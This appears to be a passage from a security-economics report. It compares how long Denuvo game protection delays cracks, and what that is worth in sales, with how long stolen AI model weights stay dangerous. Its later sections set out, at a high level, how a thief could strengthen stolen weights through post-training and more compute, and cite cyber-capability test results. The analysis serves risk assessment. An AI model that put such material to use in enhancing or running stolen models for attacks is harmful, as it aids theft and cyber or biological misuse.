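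The new protection may not account for the whole delay of about three weeks, because the people who made bypasses were also in disarray. DenuvOwO had announced its end on 28 September. ARTIFACT, a newcomer, had bypassed *EA Sports FC 27* and *Ace Combat 8*. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT обновил гипервизор-взломы для Borderlands 4, Crimson Desert, Hello Kitty* reported that ARTIFACT then started updating DenuvOwO's old releases. After that, ARTIFACT disappeared for several weeks. PlayGround.ru's *У Irdeto опять проблемы* reported the return around 23 October, with a bypass for a new *Final Fantasy* game. A bypass for *Galactic Racer* followed about six days later. The updated protection resisted for less than a week if ARTIFACT started on it only after returning, but it accounts for most of the delay if ARTIFACT spent the absence working on it.

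Either way, the improvement delayed attackers on the first games that used it, but hardly at all on the games that followed. ARTIFACT bypassed *Phantom Blade Zero* on the day it came out, shortly after the bypass for *Galactic Racer*, and PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* announced that release-day cracks were back. In early December, PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters* reported another release-day crack. To get three weeks of protection for every title, Irdeto would have to change its defence against hypervisors about as often as its customers release games.

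### The lawsuit against voices38

Denuvo, Irdeto's subsidiary, was also trying to reduce the number of attackers. In September it filed a complaint against voices38 in a federal court in California. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of the 26 games, so it relied on the part of American copyright law that bans breaking digital locks and lets anyone harmed by this sue. As far as Van der Sar knows, this was the first time Denuvo had sued a cracker in a US court. The company wants damages and an order that would also cover future games.

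The suit may have had its greatest effect on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name, which gave up two weeks later. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited the risk of legal action. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, wondered whether Irdeto had hoped for this side effect. Any such benefit was brief, because ARTIFACT took over within days. MKDev had published its method with documentation, so a successor did not have to rediscover it, whereas Voksi's successors apparently had to rediscover parts of Voksi's work.

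Denuvo has not found out who voices38 is. It first made 46 requests for data about one Discord account, one Reddit profile and seven Steam profiles. The judge, Haywood Gilliam, questioned whether identifying one person required so much private information (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*). Denuvo cut the list to nine requests, dropping its demands for payment data and login records, and the court approved them on 16 October.

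The companies' answers did little to identify the cracker. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord returned a single page on a deleted account, with no email address, telephone number or IP address. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for all seven Steam accounts, but the accounts had seven different email addresses and various billing names, and the records pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. One Steam account was created on 13 October 2025, the same day as the Discord account. Most of its logins came from IP addresses in Germany, and somebody deleted it on the day the court approved the requests.

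In late November Denuvo asked for 90 more days, until mid-March, to pursue email providers, internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency payments. Sobiraj expects this to fail too. Soon after the suit began, the cracker wrote on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal", and the cracks have continued so far. PlayGround.ru reported a crack of *Galactic Racer*, and one of *Phantom Blade Zero* followed in late November, less than a month after that game's release.

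This case differs from Voksi's largely because the American court knows the defendant only by a pseudonym, voices38. Bulgarian police were able to find Voksi and confiscate his machines, which stopped his work immediately. Denuvo could still win by default if voices38 never appears, and Van der Sar expects such a judgment to make it easier to have accounts and download links removed. That might make cracks harder to find but would not prevent anyone from making them.

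### AI and the shortage of skill

AI tools could change the supply of skilled labour more than any arrest. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on hobbyists using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing, because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can compare the reconstruction with the original.

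The same tools may not be able to crack Denuvo, because anti-tamper software, unlike an ordinary game's code, is designed to mislead anyone reading it. The tools also can't rely on automatic comparison, because there is no finished crack to compare with. An agent can easily test whether the altered game starts, but a hidden check may do its damage hours later, as in *Year of the Dragon*, and detecting that takes much more testing.

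On the other hand, Voksi spent most of those two months patiently analyzing confusing code, and AI agents might shorten that work. The 2026 paper *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* is an attempt to prepare language models for part of it. Help from AI could explain voices38's growing output during 2026, but a year's practice and better conventional tools could explain it just as well. The possibility matters to sellers even without proof, because a delay that depends on a shortage of experts would shrink if software could replace them.

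### Why past delays are a poor guide to the next

The time to crack a game is the wait until a capable person starts working on it plus the time that person then needs. Published dates give only the total. If *Mortal Kombat 1* went uncracked for so long almost entirely because no capable person was working on it, its protection may have been no stronger than that of a game cracked in a week. A new version of Denuvo can lengthen the work, but a publisher has little influence over the wait, which depends on the interests, spare time and legal troubles of a few people.

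A class break is another problem because it makes games fail together. An estimate based on sixteen games treats them as sixteen separate trials of the protection, but games that share a weakness are closer to a single trial. In January 2026, dozens of protected games remained uncracked, some after several years. By the end of April, one method had cracked nearly all of them, which nobody could have predicted from how long they had lasted.

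The publisher of *Phantom Blade Zero* had more recent evidence but did no better. In mid-October, the latest protection was still unbroken on *Galactic Racer*, DenuvOwO had disbanded, and ARTIFACT had been silent for some time. *Phantom Blade Zero* went on sale about two weeks later, and ARTIFACT released a bypass the same day.

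## What a crack-free window is worth in sales

A publisher that cannot predict how long its protection will last can still estimate what each week of it would be worth. *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, is the most direct attempt. The journal *Entertainment Computing* put it online in 2024. Denuvo's product manager was citing this study when he said that an early crack costs about a fifth of revenue.

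### How Volckmann measured the loss

Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers seldom release sales figures for individual games, so he used a substitute. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new Steam user reviews with, for single-player games, the average number of people playing. A cracked copy normally runs without Steam, so pirates should barely affect either number. Reviews are still an imperfect guide to revenue, since a review counts the same whether the customer paid full price in the first week or a quarter of that a year later. News of a crack might also prompt annoyed customers to write reviews, which would hide part of the loss.

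He also needed to know what a cracked game would have sold if nobody had cracked it. TechSpot reports that he relied on the apparent randomness of cracks. Suppose two games sell equally well for two weeks, and crackers break one of them at the start of the third. If the cracked game sells 40,000 copies that week and the other sells 50,000, the crack seems to have reduced sales by 10,000 copies, or 20 percent. Other differences between the two games could also explain the gap, but over dozens of games these should mostly cancel out, provided crackers don't favour games whose sales were about to fall faster anyway.

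Volckmann looked for such a pattern and found that a game's price, genre or popularity did not predict how soon crackers would break it. That is plausible, since cracking depended so much on the spare time of a few people. But Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* mentions that cracking groups had to be interested in the game in the first place. Crackers prefer famous games, and a heavily advertised game may sell a larger share of its copies in the first few days than an obscure one. Its sales would then drop faster with or without a crack, so the comparison would overstate the crack's effect.

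App2Top reports that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20 percent less in total than it would have if the protection had held. A crack after six weeks costs 5 percent, and one after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. KitGuru adds that a crack reduced revenue by about 19 percent in each week. If so, late cracks do little damage because few sales are left to lose, not because people who pirate older games would never have bought them. Heise's *Games* reports that the difference between cracked and uncracked games shrank every week, which is compatible with a steady 19 percent loss if Heise means the difference in money rather than in percent.

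Across all the games, Denuvo protected about 15 percent of average revenue, according to TechSpot. Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping it longer than three months and thought removing it then might win over some customers who dislike it.

### The loss as a formula

A simple model reproduces these figures. Let d be the share of sales that a crack displaces while it is available, and R(t) the share of a game's revenue that is still to come t weeks after release. A crack in week t then costs the publisher a share of total revenue equal to

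L(t) = d × R(t).

As an illustration, suppose that sales fall by the same proportion every week, so that R(t) = e^(−kt), and count a crack in the first week as arriving at time zero. Since R(0) is 1, d must be 20 percent. For the loss to be 5 percent after six weeks, e^(−6k) has to equal one quarter, which makes k about 0.23 per week. The avoidable loss then halves every three weeks:

L(t) = 20% × 2^(−t/3).

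| Weeks until the crack | Revenue still to come | Revenue lost | Revenue saved, compared with a crack at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 79% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 12 | 6% | 1.25% | 18.75% |

The result for week twelve agrees with Volckmann's "nearly zero", but this is a weak test, because an exponential curve can pass through any two falling points and many other curves would also end near zero. The fit also depends on the choice of time zero. If first-week cracks count as arriving at the end of that week, the loss halves every two and a half weeks, and d rises to 26 percent. KitGuru's weekly figure of 19 percent fits the first version better.

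In this model, the first three weeks of protection are worth as much as all later weeks combined. At launch, an extra week of protection is worth about 4 percent of revenue, but after a month and a half it is worth only 1 percent.

The steep start also means that putting the typical time to crack into the formula understates the average loss. For the sixteen Denuvo games in the survival estimate, the median was 41 days, and a crack on that day costs about 5 percent of revenue. Averaging the formula over all the estimated crack times gives a loss of about 7 percent, because the few games cracked at launch lose so much. Protection would then save about 13 percent of revenue on average, close to Volckmann's 15 percent for a different and larger set of games.

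If a bypass displaces as many sales as a crack, the saving for the sixteen games drops to about 10 percent. For the five released in 2026, it is only about 2 percent, because pirates could play four of them by the end of launch day. But Volckmann's data end three years before the hypervisor bypass, so they cannot show how many sales it displaces.

### Customers who stay away

All 86 games had Denuvo, but a publisher deciding whether to buy it needs a comparison with games that never had any. Let b be the share of revenue that a game loses because some customers refuse to buy anything with Denuvo, c the price of the protection, and S the revenue the game would earn with no piracy and no Denuvo. If crackers would break an unprotected game at launch, the net gain from protection that lasts t weeks is roughly

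gain = S × [d × (1 − R(t)) − b] − c.

In Volckmann's comparison, b and c cancel out because they apply to both cracked and uncracked games. If Denuvo put off 5 percent of customers (an invented figure), six weeks of protection would still raise revenue by 10 percent before subtracting Denuvo's price, but one week would lower it by about 1 percent.

The best evidence that b can be large comes from music. Record labels dropped copy protection from their catalogues at different times, so *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) could compare albums that had just lost their protection with albums that still had it. Removing the protection raised digital sales by 10 percent overall, but the best-selling albums gained nothing. TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?* reports that the gain was 30 percent for lower-selling albums, and 41 percent for older albums that had sold fewer than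 25,000 copies.

Copy protection on music probably did little to delay piracy, since the same songs were easy to find without it. Zhang therefore measured b in a market where t was close to zero. Protection also made songs less useful, because customers could not freely copy them to other devices, whereas most players of a game with Denuvo never reach its device limit. So the 10 percent is a poor estimate of b for games. The difference between small and large sellers may apply better to games. Denuvo's typical customers sell big, heavily marketed games, which resemble the albums that gained nothing when the labels removed their protection. A small studio that depends on players recommending its game to each other has more reason to worry that protection will reduce its sales.

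For games, the closest evidence is about ratings. According to a summary by Rotterdam School of Management, *Revenge after "Freebies" Are Gone?*, a paper by its researcher Zike Cao, found that Denuvo leads to significantly lower user ratings on the review site Metacritic. The title suggests that at least some of the anger comes from people who had hoped to play for free. A bad rating from someone who was never going to pay doesn't directly lose a sale, but it might discourage people who would have paid. Nobody can put a value on b without knowing how many sales a lower rating prevents.

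### The price of protection

Denuvo does not publish its prices, but in 2020 the ransomware gang Egregor leaked files from the German studio Crytek. The files included what looked like a Denuvo contract to protect new versions of Crytek's *Crysis* games. Gamepressure's *We Know How Much Crytek Pays for DRM in Crysis Remastered* lists a fee of €140,000 for twelve months and €2,000 for each month after that. Crytek would owe another €60,000 if customers activated more than half a million copies in the first 30 days, and €10,000 for each additional online shop. According to TechSpot, the €140,000 covered two parts of the protection, priced at €60,000 and €80,000, and was due separately for each of two games.

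The reports disagree about what the €126,000 in the same document is. Gamepressure treats it as the part of the fee due on 31 March 2021, while DSOGaming describes it as a lower fee that would apply if the game came out before that date. The difference is too small to affect the calculation much.

Setting the gain to zero gives the revenue at which protection pays for itself:

S = c / [d × (1 − R(t)) − b].

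With a fee of €140,000 and the illustrative curve, the results are as follows.

| Protection lasts | Break-even revenue if no customers stay away | If 5% stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €3.4 million | never pays |
| 3 weeks | €1.4 million | €2.8 million |
| 6 weeks | €0.9 million | €1.4 million |
| 12 weeks | €0.7 million | €1.0 million |

At €20 a copy after the shop's share, €0.9 million is about 47,000 copies. The fee is small for a big publisher. A game that sold half a million copies in its first month at that price would bring in €10 million, and the protection would cost 2 percent of that, even with the surcharge. For such a game, the decision depends on how long the protection lasts and how many customers it drives away. The fee matters more to small studios, and to everyone when protection fails quickly. If the average saving were only the 2 percent calculated for the games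 of 2026, a game would need revenue of nearly €7 million to cover the fee, even if the protection drove nobody away.

These terms also cast doubt on Tom's Hardware's suggestion that publishers might drop Denuvo after twelve weeks to save money. Under Crytek's contract, doing so would save almost nothing, because the fee covered a full year. After that, €2,000 a month is so little for a large company that it might keep paying just to avoid preparing and testing a new version. But this is one contract for reissues of old games, and other publishers' terms may be quite different.

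### What surveys of pirates found

Another way to estimate the harm is to ask people what they buy and what they pirate. The European Commission paid the research firm Ecorys €360,000 for a large study of this kind. Ecorys finished it in May 2015, but few people knew it existed until more than two years later, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency*.

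For *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (2015), van der Ende, Poort and colleagues surveyed internet users in six countries about music, films, books and games. They wanted to estimate the displacement rate, the number of legal purchases or viewings that people give up for every 100 illegal ones. Simply comparing pirates with everyone else would give the wrong answer, because people who love games are likely to both buy and pirate more of them, so piracy would appear to increase sales. They tried to correct for this by asking how interested people were in each kind of content. They also looked for characteristics that might make someone more likely to pirate without otherwise affecting what they buy, such as a relaxed attitude to unrelated kinds of bad behaviour.

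The European copyright infringement study found no robust evidence that piracy displaced sales of games, music or books, though it cautioned that this did not prove there was no effect. For games, it estimated 24 additional legal transactions for every 100 illegal ones, according to Video Games Europe's *European copyright infringements study lacks understanding of industry sales and economics*. The trade association has an interest in disputing that estimate, but it quotes the study's own warning that "not too much significance should be attached" to the rates. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, puts the margin of error at 45 percent. If that means 45 percentage points, as seems likely, the true figure could be anywhere from 21 fewer legal transactions per 100 illegal ones to 69 more.

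So the survey does not contradict Volckmann, because a range that wide includes substantial losses. Van der Ende and colleagues also counted games of every age and kind, most of which had already earned most of their money, while Volckmann looked at the first weeks of protected PC games. The survey's one robust result is that every ten illegal viewings of recent top films displaced four legal ones. Those films are the closest thing in the survey to a newly released big game. The researchers got this result by asking people about 100 particular films, which let them compare the same person's behaviour from one film to the next, and they recommended the approach for other kinds of content.

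The revenue lost to piracy depends on the amount of piracy as well as the displacement rate. The films had a rate of 40 percent but lost only about 5 percent of sales, which implies roughly one illegal viewing for every eight legal ones. A game with a much lower rate can lose more if enough people pirate it. JIPEL cites an estimate by Sports Interactive, which makes the *Football Manager* games, that only 1.7 percent of illegal downloads would otherwise have been sales. The studio still put the lost revenue at about $3.7 million. At that rate, a game would lose a fifth of its potential sales only if it had nearly twelve illegal downloads for every copy it could have sold. Either the games Volckmann studied were pirated on that scale, or a larger share of their pirates would otherwise have paid.

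The survey also asked pirates what they would have been willing to pay for the last item they pirated. For games, their answers roughly matched shop prices, so the researchers concluded that lower prices would not reduce piracy. This weakens the case of sellers who see regional pricing as the remedy, though an average over six European countries may not reflect poorer ones. It also gives some support to Denuvo's belief that part of the audience could pay and would if no free copy were available.

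### 3DM's pause and Capcom's bestseller

In February 2016, the cracking group 3DM said it would stop cracking single-player games from the Chinese New Year and check after a year whether legitimate sales had grown, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Group Suspends New Cracks to Measure Impact on Sales*. The group was having great trouble cracking *Just Cause 3* at the time, which may have been another reason for the pause.

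The plan could not have shown much. Other groups kept cracking games, and 3DM said cracks from overseas would still appear on its forum. A rise in Chinese sales could also have come from better games or a growing market. Comparing sales with those of online multiplayer games, which are harder to pirate, would have helped, because a growing market should raise sales of both kinds, while an end to cracks should mainly raise sales of single-player games.

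The hypervisor bypass came closer to a real experiment because it broke many games at about the same time, so the crackers' preferences influenced the timing less than usual. Someone could compare sales of these games before and after the bypass with sales of similar games that never had Denuvo. Most of the bypassed games were probably too old to have many sales left to lose, so the comparison would better test Volckmann's claim about late cracks than the claim about early ones.

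Pirates could play *Resident Evil Requiem* from its release on 27 February 2026, when nearly all of its sales were still at risk. Even so, Capcom announced that the game had passed 5 million sales on 4 March (*Resident Evil Requiem Surpasses 5 Million Units!*, 2026) and 6 million on 16 March (*Resident Evil Requiem Sales Exceed 6 Million Units!*, 2026), and said no game in the series had reached 6 million faster. The previous game, a remake of *Resident Evil 4*, took nearly four months to pass 5 million, according to VGC's *At 5 million sales, Resident Evil Requiem is likely the series’ biggest*.

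These figures could support either side. A critic of Denuvo can point out that the game broke records while pirates were already playing it, and Denuvo can reply that most pirates had no convenient copy until the crack six weeks later. Nobody can observe how *Requiem* would have sold without the bypass. Capcom's totals also combine PC sales with sales on three consoles, so even a severe loss on PC might not stand out.

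The figures are more useful for checking how fast sales fall. GosuGamers' *Capcom confirms Resident Evil Requiem has sold eight million units* (2026) reports the total from Capcom's results for the quarter that ended in June. More than 60 percent of those eight million copies therefore sold in the first six days, compared with 18 percent on the illustrative curve. After that, sales fell more slowly than on the curve, with up to a quarter of the copies selling between mid-March and the end of June. If PC sales followed the same pattern and a crack displaces a fifth of sales, six days of protection would save a game like this about 12 percent of its sales, compared with less than 4 percent on the curve.

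## How long stolen weights stay dangerous

Sales of a new game fall within weeks. The misuse value of stolen model weights can also fall, even though the weights stay the same, because it depends on what is freely available, which changes every few months. If misuse value never fell, a short delay would achieve almost nothing.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Count time in months from the day the supplier installs the weights on a customer's machines, and suppose a thief obtains them after L months. Let h(t) be the harm that the theft adds in month t. The added harm stops after E months, when an equally capable open-weight model comes out or when defences make the capability useless, whichever happens first. The total is

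A(L) = Σ h(t), added up over the months from L to E.

If the harm is the same every month, the total is h × (E − L), and a lock that holds for L months avoids L/E of the harm that an immediate theft would have caused. If E is 12 months, a three-month lock avoids a quarter of the harm, and a 12-month lock avoids all of it. If neither open weights nor defences ever arrive, the harm continues, and a three-month lock avoids only 3/120, or 2.5 percent, of the harm over ten years.

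The lock still has value despite the low percentage, because it prevents three months of harm in both cases. The remaining harm is nine months' worth in the first case and 117 months' worth in the second.

The same sum works for a single catastrophic attack if h(t) is the chance of an attack in month t times the damage it would do. If the chance is one in a thousand each month, an immediate theft adds about a 1.2 percent chance of an attack over 12 months and about an 11 percent chance over ten years.

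### How soon open-weight models catch up

Researchers usually estimate the catch-up time by testing the best open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed model first did equally well. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and lists its estimates by date in *Open-weight models*. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity.

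Governments run their own tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* gives the US government's test results for an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

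Two other comparisons use different methods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long an open model took to beat each of a selection of notable closed models. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | Skills tested | Open-weight models behind by |
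|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| NIST, July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| NIST, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Coding, research and office work | 4.8–6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
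| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 months |

Most of the estimates fall between four and seven months. A three-month lock avoids 75 percent of the added harm if E is four months, 43 percent if E is seven months, and 30 percent if E is ten months.

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's tests, which measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, suggest that it is. Cloutier and colleagues found that each time closed models took a big step forward, open models caught up in half the time they had needed before, taking eight and a half months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. But Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek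 released its R1 model.

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many developers of both open and closed models buy training data for the tests on which they trail. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher on their tests.

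A model can also be close to the leading models on most skills but far behind on a dangerous one. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability in July (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

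Rankings can change within weeks. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor scored 55 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best closed model. In early December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave it 46 or 47 points on an index of the same name, 11 or 12 behind the leaders. The index had probably changed, along with the competing models.

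Estimates of this kind rely on past data, so they can be too low when closed models have just jumped ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate of six to seven months. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 for cybersecurity, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165). In late October no open-weight model had matched either April model on this index, so catching up with them takes at least six months. This is a minimum, like the survival time of a game that had not been cracked when last reported on. By then the best closed models had reached 171.

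AISI said the April models were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Someone who stole GPT-6 Astra today might therefore keep a lead for longer than the table suggests.

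The estimates count from a closed model's public release. If a bank installs the model two months later, a thief who copies it there has already lost two months of the lead. A thief who breaks into the developer's own servers could gain time instead, because those servers may hold unreleased models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so an early theft could have added about seven months to the thief's lead.

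### Whether dangerous open models will keep coming

All of this assumes that someone will keep publishing capable models. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from three Chinese developers, and all three limited their releases in some way in the second half of the year.

Z.ai set the mildest limit. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had trained the model for this work, and gave selected security partners access first. A two-week delay adds very little to a catch-up time of half a year.

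*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to make its model worse at hacking by removing security-related material from two stages of training. On tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent within three attempts, and the release version solved 81 percent. The reduction is small, and the released model is still much better at these tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot made that a rule, its models' catch-up time would never be less than three months, though Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison.

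DeepSeek went furthest on paper, with a policy published on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for running a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that DeepSeek would test each model, without the filters it uses online, for risks from cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model could be released after routine checks. One that matched or beat it would first need an analysis of whether it came too close to certain "red lines". If it also matched the leading closed models in one of the risk areas, DeepSeek would withhold the weights unless the analysis showed an adequate safety margin. Guancha noticed the next day that the document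 had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that users had saved.

Even if DeepSeek follows this policy, stolen weights would probably lose their misuse value eventually. The strictest condition applies to models that match the leading closed ones at the time. A closed model stolen a year earlier will usually have fallen behind the leaders, so DeepSeek could release an equally capable model under the middle condition. Only a red line that stayed fixed while models improved could keep a capability out of open releases permanently. How soon DeepSeek can release a model also depends on the least cautious developer, because any company that releases a stronger open model raises the level below which DeepSeek needs only routine checks.

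Governments might regulate open models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to do so. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American limits on access to computing power may have more effect. EconoTimes reported in November that Z.ai's next major model might slip into 2027 and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

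Other companies could replace any developer that stopped, because the computation needed to match an existing model keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls about sixfold every year, or 36-fold in two years. Interconnects expects very strong hacking ability to spread through another model if not through GLM-5.3.

So for hacking, E seems likely to be months, or a year or two if several of these limits take effect. It could be longer for biological weapons, because a developer can hold back or weaken that one capability and still publish a model that is useful for almost everything else. Developers therefore have little commercial reason not to do so.

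### How a stolen model can get better

The example assumes constant harm, but a thief may learn to do more with the same weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it write many answers and pick the best. It converts each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training.

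More recent models show larger effects. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Z.ai only extended post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks that a computer can check. Qubrid, a company that rents out AI computing, reports that the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on a difficult test of computer work and from 46.2 to 66.9 on a programming test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier, the model's ability to exploit security flaws grew steadily during that training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack.

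Few thieves could repeat this. Z.ai has worked on language models for years, and Interconnects attributes Z.ai's success to skill and a large supply of practice tasks. A government could hire people with that skill, and according to Interconnects a growing industry in China sells such tasks. A criminal gang would more likely download and adapt tools that others have written for open-weight models.

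Running a model for longer can also make it better at hacking. The Decoder reports a study that measured hacking ability by how long the same work would take a human expert. With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours when it could read and write two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. A thief who can afford five times as much computing therefore has a considerably more dangerous model.

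When harm grows over time, the value of a lock depends on why the harm grows. Suppose the monthly harm rises steadily and doubles over 12 months. If it rises with the calendar, for example because computing gets cheaper for everybody, a three-month lock removes the three least harmful months and avoids 19 percent of the total, compared with 25 percent for constant harm. If it rises with the time since the theft, because the thief is still learning to use the weights, the same lock removes the last three months, when the thief would have been most capable, and avoids 31 percent.

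The thief can also extend the lead by using better methods to improve the stolen model, because an open-weight model that equals the original may not equal the improved version. But anyone can apply most of the same methods to the open model, so the lead grows only if the thief is better at improving models than everyone who works on open ones. That seems unlikely except for a well-funded state.

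### What it costs to run stolen weights

Stolen weights should become more useful as computing gets cheaper, but the best-known figures exaggerate the effect. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five to ten times a year and attributes it to economic forces as well as more efficient hardware and algorithms. Both estimates compare different models at equal performance. Much of the saving comes from newer, smaller models that do the work of older, larger ones, and a thief with one fixed set of weights does not get that part of the saving.

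An attack on the Firefox browser illustrates the difference. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model then built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six Firefox versions. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $6 two years later. But someone still using GLM-5.3 would benefit mainly from better chips, and at their historical rate of a doubling every two years, the attack would still cost about $500. The true figure is probably between these, because software for running models improves too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also note in *The Epoch Brief* that new chips can speed up models by much more than the chips' raw speed suggests.

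A thief with a large stolen model may even find it cheaper to switch to an open-weight one. AISI compared models on tasks that both solved every time, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference would be smaller for a thief, who would not pay Anthropic's profit margin, but it is unlikely to disappear.

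Hardware is another obstacle. Epoch found in August 2025, according to a copy on the Longterm Wiki, that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers often tune such small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. These small models are also different from the ones that led the field a year before. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 44 such cards even at half a byte each. The leading closed models may be about as large, but their makers do not disclose their size.

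So a lone criminal with a gaming computer probably cannot run stolen frontier weights and has to wait for a small open model that is equally good. A group that can rent or buy a rack of servers can use the stolen weights immediately. Once an equally good open model runs on a single graphics card, more people can use that capability without a cloud company noticing, and a thief has little reason left to run the stolen version.

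### Four kinds of misuse

Stolen weights lose value for different reasons, depending on what the thief wants them for. The table combines the estimates above with some judgement, especially in its last two rows.

| Misuse | What makes the added harm fall | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial copying | Better closed models and cheaper open ones | Weeks to months |
| Cyberattack | Equal open models, repaired software, AI tools for defenders | About 4–7 months so far, perhaps longer for the newest models |
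| Biological misuse | Open models with the same knowledge, screening of DNA orders, vaccines and protective equipment | Unknown, possibly years |
| Fraud | Open models that are already convincing enough | Probably small from the start |

Commercial copying is the closest parallel to game piracy. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. A stolen model would therefore be several releases old within six months. By then, customers who want the best model would be using a newer one, and those who want a cheap one could use open weights. A competitor might still benefit for longer by studying the stolen model or using it to train a new one.

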